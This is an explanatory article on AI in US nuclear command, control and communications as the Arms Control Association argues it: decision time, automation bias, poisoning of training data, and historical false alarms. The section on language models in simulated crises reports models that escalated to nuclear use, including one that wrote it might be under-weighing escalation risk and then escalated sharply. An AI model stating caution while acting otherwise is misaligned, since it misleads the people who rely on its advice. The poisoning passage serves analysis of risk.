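# The Arms Control Association on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

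## What is being modernized, and who is the Arms Control Association?

The Arms Control Association is an American membership organization, founded in 1971, that promotes agreements and policies to limit nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. It publishes the journal *Arms Control Today* and is separate from the similarly named Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. One of its current subjects is the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry a leader's nuclear orders. The Association argues that AI and automation in NC3 could rush decisions, make false warnings more dangerous and push a crisis toward nuclear war. The United States is rebuilding much of its NC3, so the Pentagon is now choosing the kind of software that will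 handle nuclear warnings for decades.

Daryl Kimball, the Association's executive director, set out its present position in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy that July. He credits much of the research behind it to two colleagues, Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang. Klare, a senior fellow, has written about nuclear automation in the journal. Liang, a senior policy analyst, coordinates the Association's project on AI and nuclear "firebreaks", which are deliberate barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval.

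Jack Shanahan, whose name also comes up often, does not belong to the association. He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He wrote for *Arms Control Today* in 2025 as an outside contributor, and although Kimball's speech quotes that article, its judgments are Shanahan's, not the association's. His caution carries some weight because he otherwise strongly supports military AI. Klare reported in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (2020) that Shanahan told a Georgetown University conference in 2019 that the Defense Department had no stronger proponent of AI than himself, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

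### From sensor to launch crew

Two terms that sound alike need separating. Nuclear command and control is the authority: the president's exercise of direction over nuclear operations, through established lines of command. NC3 is the means by which the president exercises it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, complains that people often run the two together, and sets out five functions that US doctrine assigns to command and control:

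- force management, which covers the assignment, deployment and upkeep of weapons;
- planning for their use;
- situation monitoring, the collection and assessment of information on forces, possible targets and world events;
- decision-making, including the consultation that precedes an order;
- force direction, the carrying out of a decision to fire or to stop.

A president choosing among strike options is exercising command and control. The satellite that raised the alarm, the secure line to the president's advisers and the procedure the officers on the call follow are all part of NC3. The distinction matters in practice because a government can promise to keep AI away from the decision while installing it in the equipment that informs the decision.

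In a chapter of *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) describes how the equipment would work in a large attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the rising missiles. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic and would track the missiles in flight. Defense Department guidance favors two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before officers place high confidence in a warning. This preference comes from experience with false warnings of nuclear attack, which a training tape produced in 1979 and a failed computer chip produced in 1980.

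Officers then assess the data in a series of conference calls, each with its own script. The first call examines the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from prepared options or ones that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

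The Pentagon's command center, working with Strategic Command, turns that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. The message goes out simultaneously by radio, protected satellites, and aircraft that trail long wire antennas, whose very-low-frequency signals can reach submarines under water. Launch crews check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together at this stage, and most US weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code.

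Hays describes the design as an attempt to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Speed helps meet the first goal, but the second depends on obstacles to their use, some of which the designers of the electronic locks added deliberately.

### The decision clock

An intercontinental missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, an Obama-era issue brief by Brown and Lewis, subtracts the time needed to launch a missile in response. Once an order arrives, launching takes about two minutes for a land-based missile and about twelve for one on a submarine. That leaves between 18 and 28 minutes to detect the attack, work out what it is, report it upward, brief the president and get a decision. The paper estimates that the president would have "at most twelve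 minutes" of that time.

That last figure is an estimate from a 2012 commission of Global Zero, a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and it may be too high. Hays gives the warning time for an intercontinental attack as 15 to 30 minutes. At the low end, subtracting the two minutes for a silo launch would leave 13 minutes for the assessment, the briefing and the decision.

The deadline applies to one option, launch under attack, which means firing after sensors have reported an incoming attack but before anyone has confirmed a nuclear detonation. Decision time, in this debate, means the minutes a leader has to judge a warning and choose a response before losing that option. Leaders could lose it because missiles in silos sit at known locations and may not survive the strike. Submarines hidden at sea do not face the same deadline, so the 18-minute figure, which allows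 for their slower launch process, matters less than the 28-minute figure. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a later moment, after the first detonations, and calls the earlier option "launch on tactical warning".

Some missiles arrive much sooner. Klare puts the flight time of certain new hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, at as little as five minutes. At that speed a missile covers roughly 500 kilometers in five minutes, so the figure applies to weapons fired from within a region at targets such as air-defense radars and command posts, not to an attack on the American Midwest from Siberia. Klare worries that many of these missiles could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and that five minutes is very little time to find out which. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast would also leave only minutes. Shanahan points out that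 in a slower crisis, a leader considering nuclear use could have days or weeks. But the system has to work in the worst case, when the president has only twelve minutes.

### Why rebuild it, and at what cost

One reason to modernize the system is its age. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described it as a legacy of the Cold War, "last comprehensively updated almost three decades ago". According to Klare's account of the review, many radars and satellites had been upgraded, but much of the hardware and software connecting them was obsolete, and cyberattacks were a growing threat.

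The other large worry is that China and Russia have been developing weapons that can attack satellites. The United States has relied on a few very expensive satellites for missile warning. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". The replacements Hays lists include infrared warning satellites in several orbits, a ground system to process their data, protected communications satellites to take over by the 2030s, and a successor to the aging aircraft that would serve as the president's airborne command post.

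The rebuilding also brings a risk. Many of the old components are analog, which shields them from some kinds of cyberattack, and Hays sees new openings for intruders where old equipment connects to digital equipment. Modernizing a part does not necessarily make it secure, but keeping the old one is also risky because obsolete hardware fails.

Klare wrote in 2020 that modernizing NC3 would cost $77 billion over ten years. That figure is the Congressional Budget Office's 2019 estimate for all command, control, communications and early-warning systems. SpaceNews correctly described it at the time as the cost to "maintain and modernize" them, and noted that it was about $19 billion higher than the estimate from two years earlier.

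The Congressional Budget Office (2023) put the same category at $117 billion for 2023 to 2032, of which about $59 billion was for modernization. The latest estimate, from the Congressional Budget Office (2025), is $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, of which $79 billion is for modernization. Klare's $77 billion is comparable to the $154 billion total, not to the modernization figure, so the estimate has doubled in six years. Some of the rise is inflation, because the Office does not adjust these sums for it, and some comes from the later ten-year window, which covers different years of the program.

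Early warning accounts for $78 billion of the $154 billion, or about half. The Office links its higher modernization estimate to new Space Force plans for many more satellites to detect and track missiles. More satellites mean more data for the same people to read in the same few minutes, and Klare reports that advocates of automation base their case on too much information and too little time.

### How far AI has entered

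NC3 has used simple automation for decades, for example in launch-detection radars. The 2018 review named better decision support as a goal, but not more automation. A decision-support system is software that summarizes data or proposes courses of action to a human who decides. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether machine learning has been added to NC3 since the review, partly because the military's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified. The public evidence is mostly statements by current and former officials, which are not entirely consistent.

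In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. He thought AI was all but certain to enter indirectly, through the intelligence and conventional military systems that feed the nuclear ones.

The first half of that judgment looks too strong. In support of human control, Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up decision-making and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Hays quotes the passage at greater length, and it shows that between those two sentences Cotton also spoke of opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". That is close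 to a statement of intent, though the mention of a gap indicates that the adoption had not yet happened. In the same testimony, Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

Russia is also a doubtful case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership in Moscow, and Klare cites Russian media reports that it still exists and uses some form of AI. Press reports are only weak evidence about a secret system.

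Six months after Shanahan's article, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further than Cotton had, writing in a statement to a House subcommittee dated March 17, 2026, that "AI and ML are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. Kimball cites the line as a sign of how quickly AI is moving into nuclear operations.

Correll's sentence supports less than that, because it is about a whole command, whose staff plan operations and study intelligence as well as overseeing NC3. It ties the claim to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce and to the interpretation of large streams of data. It mentions no warning sensor, attack conference or launch order, so it cannot show that AI has a place in any of those. It is still relevant, because situation monitoring is one of the five functions of nuclear command and control on Shanahan's list, and interpreting streams of data sounds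 much like monitoring. Shanahan and Correll could both be right about the equipment if the command now uses AI for much of its reading but the certified path from satellite to president still has none.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, which was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. The one exception they named was continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Software that protects the network is part of NC3 by any ordinary definition, but its role is very different from advising a president.

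Early warning is the most likely place for AI to enter next. The current infrared satellites have passed a formal certification meant to ensure that they add no error or ambiguity to the nuclear chain of command. Many of the new satellites will not be certified, and the military is deploying them faster than it is working out how to certify them. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to the new satellites' lower-quality data, and how anyone can vouch for the result if AI has combined the data.

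## How could AI shorten decision time and make a false warning more dangerous?

According to Klare, advocates of automation want AI to sort incoming satellite, radar and aircraft data, pick out what matters, and then give commanders, including the president, a list of possible responses. Klare accepts that people may keep the final authority to launch, but he worries that machines will already have done most of the work of judging the enemy's moves and ruling out options, leaving the president to choose from those that remain.

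In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further and proposed, on the website War on the Rocks, an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. Shanahan publicly rejected the idea that year. Most of the dispute is about the steps before the decision to launch, as the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Lin also thinks that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make that decision, but this overlooks Lowther and McGiffin.

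### Where the saved minutes go

Faster analysis ought to give the president more time to decide, because a missile from Siberia takes the same half hour to arrive whatever software analyzes the radar data. AI would shorten deliberation only if people used the time saved on assessment for something else.

Conventional war offers some evidence that this happens. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. Information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The command seems to have used much of the time it saved to strike more targets.

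*Assessing the Dangers* (Klare 2023), an Association report that updates Klare's 2020 article, describes a test in which people had even less of a role. In September 2020, Air Force software interpreted sensor data, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. Will Roper, the project's acquisition chief, said this was easy machine to machine and "impossible" human to human. Once a military plans around that speed, anyone who stops to ask a question delays the operation.

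Nuclear orders still go through conference calls, scripts and codes, so faster conventional targeting does not automatically mean faster nuclear orders. But a crisis short of a missile attack has no fixed deadline, and a government that decides faster leaves its opponent less time. Shanahan judged in 2025 that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### Training on a war that has never happened

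Machine learning finds patterns in examples, but there are no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country. Klare points out that developers would have to train their models on war games and simulations, which cannot accurately predict how leaders will behave. He quotes analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who wrote in 2019 that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack.

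In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an Arms Control Association issue brief, Klare and Liang imagine an early-warning model trained on thousands of simulations of a "bolt from the blue", an all-out surprise nuclear attack. The model could overfit, which means fitting its training examples so closely that it picks up accidental features that do not hold elsewhere. It could then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

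Klare and Liang do not say which accidental feature might cause the mistake, but a radar outage could. Suppose the people who wrote the simulations assumed that a careful attacker would first knock out a certain radar. In nearly every simulated attack, the radar goes dark a few minutes before the missiles appear, so the model learns to treat a dark radar as a sign of nuclear attack. If an enemy then hits that radar with a conventional missile during a regional war, the model reports that a nuclear assault is probably under way. The model computes its score from a vast number of internal parameters, so the officers on the call cannot easily see that the score depends on one radar. Klare and Liang think that a single nuclear explosion, set off as a demonstration, could cause the same error.

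Ordinary testing might not catch the fault. If the developers test the model on simulations held back from training, it will score well, because those simulations contain the same assumption. They could add simulated conventional wars to the training data, but these would include only the openings that somebody had thought of.

This argument is stronger against software that interprets a launch than against software that recognizes one. Militaries have recorded real missile tests and space launches for decades, so a model that recognizes a launch from its heat can learn from real examples. Nobody has a record of how a nuclear attack begins, or of what distinguishes it from a conventional one. Klare and Liang call it "premature" to rely on algorithms trained on synthetic data for pattern analysis in early warning, but they do not separate these two tasks.

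An enemy could also cause a fault on purpose through data poisoning, which means secretly altering the training data so that the model later fails in a way that suits the attacker. This could produce a faulty warning. Klare and Liang add that a government too confident that it has poisoned an enemy's model might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid.

### Trusting the machine

A false warning does less harm if the person who receives it doubts it. Klare therefore worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. He imagines a president who hears of an incoming attack, has to decide at once, and accepts the computer's advice to retaliate without considering alternatives. Lin describes an extreme version, in which an automated chain turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation and the national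 leader is the only person involved. The leader is technically a human in the loop, but gets all their information about the attack from the machine.

Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer or keep it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

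The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials counted, and the civilians in 9%. These percentages understate the problem because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include participants who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

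The cadets' lower error rate is mildly reassuring about training, although the study cannot prove that training caused it. It tells us much less about a president, because the researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer with their own eyes, and a president cannot look at the missile. The study also left out cases in which a machine fails to raise an alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. People could therefore find it hardest to doubt a warning system with a long record of being right.

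### From a conventional war to a nuclear alarm

Besides software inside the warning system, Klare describes a second route to danger, which starts with entanglement. Nuclear and conventional forces and command systems are entangled when they are shared or depend on each other, which can make an action against one look like an attack on the other. The Pentagon is building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. Hyten said in 2020 that "NC3 will operate in significant elements of JADC2", though some parts would have to stay separate. In 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

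Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into nuclear intelligence systems, change their assessment of the threat and raise the alert level. Hyten's and Richard's statements support the claim that conventional and nuclear command systems overlap, but they do not establish that data flows automatically in this way.

Klare and Liang also describe a danger on the attacker's side. At the start of a war, military staff would normally check a plan for strikes that might look like an attempt to disarm the enemy's nuclear forces. Software that drafts such plans might check more options, faster. But if its programmers coded it badly or trained it on incomplete data, it could give too little weight to the risk of escalation and recommend striking a command post that also serves nuclear forces. If the weapons are partly autonomous as well, the people overseeing the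 software and those overseeing the weapons could each miss the problem. An accident could also be dangerous, such as a faulty drone damaging a nuclear missile launcher during a crisis.

In the most dramatic version, which Klare calls a "flash war", one country's system misreads an opponent's move as a sign of attack, and other computers order preparations to retaliate. The opponent's system detects these preparations and orders its own, and the cycle ends in nuclear war. The term is modeled on the stock market's flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another. Klare credits the warning to Paul Scharre in *Assessing the Dangers*.

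This could happen at machine speed only if governments let computers order those preparations. Trading algorithms are allowed to trade, but Klare cites no country that lets its computers put nuclear forces on alert. It could happen more slowly without that permission if officers on both sides approved their computers' recommendations.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games simulating nuclear crises. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

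At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to make a concession. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

The result for deadlines supports the Association less directly than it appears to. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other details. More importantly, a deadline in these games was the turn on which a losing side would lose for good. It did not reduce the model's time to think, as a shorter decision time would for a president.

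Klare wrote in 2020 that machines are incapable of doubt. Payne's games also complicate that claim, because language models can now express doubt fluently. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated sharply on the same turn. A commander reading that sentence might reasonably have expected more caution.

A study with a different design found much less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats. The model most likely to choose nuclear use did so 1.9% of the time.

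The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in a new random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some variation was expected because they ran the models at a setting that allows it. The variation still matters for a menu of options, because a commander who asks once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

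Neither experiment included human decision-makers, live sensor data or any NC3 software. The results give reasons to be careful about asking a language model for advice in a crisis, but they cannot show how often a warning system would be wrong or whether officers would believe it.

### AI that the president never sees

Shanahan thinks the debate focuses too much on the nuclear system itself. The Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. An error in one of these could spread to others and grow as it spreads. He particularly worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events.

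In a hypothetical case, an analyst uses a language model to summarize reports of foreign troop movements, and the summary leaves out the word "possibly". A second program combines the summary with other intelligence, and an officer puts the result in a briefing. The president hears that the enemy is mobilizing. Every person in the chain has done their job, and no AI was used in an NC3 system. If another agency has used the same model on the same reports, its briefing will look like independent confirmation.

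Automation bias usually affects people who know a machine is advising them. Here the president does not know, so a warning to be skeptical of computers would not help. Shanahan thinks language models are an underestimated risk, and a more immediate one than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because federal agencies are already trying them out.

A year later, he made this concern central to a talk at an Association event. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said the gravest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", from faster decision cycles, and from AI that increasingly acts on people's behalf. His claim is harder to test than Klare's scenarios. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so his argument depends on how the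 system's parts are connected, not on a measured error rate.

### Could AI catch the false alarm?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but wants AI to help them predict how an enemy will react. His example in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) is a conventional US strike on a Chinese naval base. A model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

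Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But he offers no way to find out whether it can. China has never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check the 10% figure against a record. Lin, who favors some uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise, thinks it is poorly suited to judging intent. He prefers low-stakes tasks with a clear right answer, where people have time to review the output and the rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails.

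Lin writes briefly that AI could speed up resolving conflicting signals but could also produce more false indications of attack. Peters does not discuss false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a separate organization from the Association, covers the subject more fully. It describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. If such software worked, officers could dismiss some false alarms before they reached the president and would have more time for the rest.

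The Association's own texts barely answer the argument that AI could help tell false warnings from real ones. Klare's 2020 article lists this among the benefits that advocates expect. The corresponding sentence in the 2023 version drops it and mentions "identifying any enemy moves requiring an immediate military response" instead. Klare explains in the preface that the Association does not deny that these technologies may have military benefits, and that the report concentrates on the dangers because others have said so much about the benefits. The 2024 brief comes closest to a reply when it objects to synthetic data, but that objection has little force against a filter trained on real launches. Shanahan, an outside contributor, was more forthcoming and listed better early warning among the possible stabilizing uses of AI.

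Lin has a better objection. He thinks an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the data a real attack would produce. The tape would have passed a filter that checked speeds, altitudes and heat signatures. To catch the error, the software would have needed a separate connection to the sensors or a person who knew about the exercise.

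A filter can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real missile. Officers would therefore have to decide, in the same few minutes, how far to trust it when it shows no missile.

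## Why does the Association tie these risks to launch under attack and high alert?

A computer's mistake is most dangerous when a leader has to act on it within minutes. In a missile attack, that deadline comes from the option to launch under attack. The Association was already arguing against this option four months before Klare's 2020 article on nuclear automation, in an editorial by Kimball (2019), *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, that did not mention AI.

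Kimball noted that warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. The United States and Russia each kept hundreds of warheads on high alert, ready to fire within minutes of an order, and both presidents could retaliate before confirming a nuclear explosion on their territory. Under those policies, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Kimball also thought the policies were unnecessary because much of each country's forces would survive even a massive attack and could devastate the attacker. He wanted every nuclear-armed state to rule out using nuclear weapons until it had confirmed nuclear use on its own soil.

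In *Comments on the Nuclear Posture Review to the NPR Working Group*, Kimball (2021) proposed to the officials drafting the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy that the United States declare it does not intend to use nuclear weapons "on warning of attack (before a reported attack arrives)". He said this would reduce the risk of a nuclear war caused by a false alarm or bad intelligence. Bad intelligence would include a misleading AI summary as well as a faulty missile warning.

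### Four alarms, checked against the documents

The editorial relies on alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. All four happened, but declassified documents and later research correct several details.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes how, on November 9, 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow passed from a test into the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later Archive release. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

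Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert that night. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives a similar account, but the Archive's detailed narrative mentions only the fighters and the command post. Bomber crews did start their engines during the alarms of June 1980, which had a different cause.

A NORAD computer regularly sent other command centers the number of missiles detected, normally a row of zeros. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. On June 3 a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had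 ordered its crews to their aircraft. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed none until the twelfth minute. NORAD ruled out an attack, but officers did not close the last conference call until 32 minutes after the first false reading, when real missiles would already have landed. Technicians changed the program to catch the error, but it happened again three days later.

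Kimball's editorial merges the 1979 and 1980 alarms. In it, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gets a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and is a minute away from recommending retaliation to Carter when he learns that the alarm is false. The original version, published by Inter Press Service as *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dated the call to November 9, 1979. In March 2020, Kimball changed the date to June 3, 1980, to reflect newly declassified documents, but the editorial still blames the simulation software, which caused the November alarm. Brown wrote that the 1980 alarms "cannot be traced to improper test procedures", and the same distinction appears in a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent him.

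The new date is probably right. William Odom, the military assistant who called Brzezinski, wrote that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference on June 3. Brzezinski also remembered hearing of 250 missiles and then 2,200, which is closer to the 220 and 2,020 on the screens in June than to the 1,400 in November.

The corrected story gives some support to both sides. Brown told Carter that the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false, because the radars and satellites were detecting nothing. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had counted seven earlier false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's confidence that an attack was real had been "no" in every case. But according to Robert Gates, who heard the story from him, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was about to advise the president, and the officers' doubts almost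 failed to reach him.

Odom already distrusted the warning systems. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an alarm in early October 1979, when the Pentagon told him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". According to von Hippel's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (2024), within days he was pressing Brzezinski to get launch under attack withdrawn. Odom thought the warning systems were inadequate and that American missiles would in any case hit silos the Soviets had already emptied.

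In the best-known false alarm, on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles. Kimball says the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the computer had apparently already sent it to the General Staff. Petrov then reported that he judged it false, partly because the satellite's visual picture showed no launch and partly because he did not expect the Americans to start a war with so few missiles. Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated" because he found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm.

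Podvig is also skeptical about the 1995 incident, in which Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident. No disinterested source has confirmed this, and Podvig cites some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked only afterward.

Podvig's research weakens these two anecdotes but strengthens Kimball's conclusion. After an alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but fired nothing. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig thinks the decision not to rely on launching on warning was perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. Another protection was that operators knew their equipment was unreliable and tended to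 treat odd signals as faults, a habit that a more accurate system would weaken.

Russian doctrine now mentions launching on reliable data about an attack. Podvig suspects the underlying procedures have changed little, but the system is secret, so this is an inference.

### How AI entered the argument

Klare's 2020 article discusses AI in terms of decision time. He credits a "cushion of time" with preventing catastrophe during past false warnings, and worries that faster weapons are removing it. He does not mention launch under attack, so readers have to infer the connection, which is that losing a few minutes matters much less to a government that plans to wait for a detonation before retaliating.

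The Arms Control Association's 2024 brief comes closer by warning that AI could worsen the old fear of "miscalculation under high alert", but it does not recommend ending either high alert or launch under attack.

Kimball made the connection explicit in his July 2026 speech, which included a move away from "prompt retaliatory nuclear counterattack" among the options for dealing with AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) repeated the proposal in September as a way to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Neither text explains how AI and prompt retaliation combine to create that risk, but the Association's other work suggests an explanation. AI could produce a false warning or make one more convincing, and launch under attack gives a leader a reason to act before the mistake is discovered.

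### AI that finds hidden missiles

AI could also push governments toward launching sooner. A second-strike force consists of the weapons expected to survive an enemy's first strike, many by hiding or moving. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) reported fears that conventional and cyber weapons might find and destroy such forces, and the 2024 brief adds AI to the technologies that raise this concern.

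Some analysts imagine swarms of underwater drones tracking missile submarines through narrow sea passages. Klare and Liang think that the sensors this would need are still immature and that truck-mounted missile launchers will become vulnerable sooner. Finding the trucks requires constant surveillance and knowledge of the crews' routines. Reconnaissance drones and software that processes radar, satellite and electronic data could help with both.

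If a country showed in an exercise or a regional war that it could do this, a rival that depended on such launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. Kimball's July speech describes other possible responses, including building more weapons and striking first in a crisis.

Kimball made the Association's older case that launch under attack is unnecessary because enough weapons would survive an attack. Better tracking would weaken that case by reducing the number that survive. The case remains strong for the United States as long as submarines can hide, but it is weaker for Russia and China, which keep many of their missiles on mobile launchers. Even so, a country may not need many surviving weapons. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United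 States.

### An illustration: one false warning, three ways

Suppose a fault at minute 0 makes American computers report 200 missiles due to land at minute 30. American missiles in silos need about two minutes to launch, so under the present posture the president has until minute 28 to order their launch. The president is briefed seven minutes before that deadline, and engineers find the fault at minute 25. The times of the briefing and the discovery are invented, but seven minutes to decide is the upper end of the three to seven minutes in Gates's account, which the National Security Archive quotes.

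| | Launch under attack | Launch under attack, faster AI assessment | Waiting for a confirmed detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers brief the president | Minute 21 | Minute 11 | Minute 21 |
| Deadline for launching the silo missiles | Minute 28 | Minute 28 | None |
| President has thought for seven minutes | Minute 28 | Minute 18 | Minute 28 |
| Engineers find the fault | Minute 25 | Minute 25 | Minute 25 |

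With a launch-under-attack policy, the outcome depends on the president's caution. A president who uses all seven minutes learns of the fault at minute 25 and gives no order, but one who decides to launch at minute 23 starts a war, because ballistic missiles cannot be recalled.

AI changes the assessment step so that the president has 17 minutes to decide instead of seven, which is safer if the president uses them. But if advisers still expect a decision after seven minutes, the launch order could go out at minute 18, well before anyone finds the fault. The same software might also detect the fault early, in which case no one would call the president.

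Under a rule of waiting for a detonation, the president would have no grounds to order a launch if minute 30 passed without an explosion, however fast the software was or however high its confidence rating. Some danger would remain, because bomber crews might still start their engines and an enemy might notice. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one in a "chain reaction", and an official could not promise that it would not.

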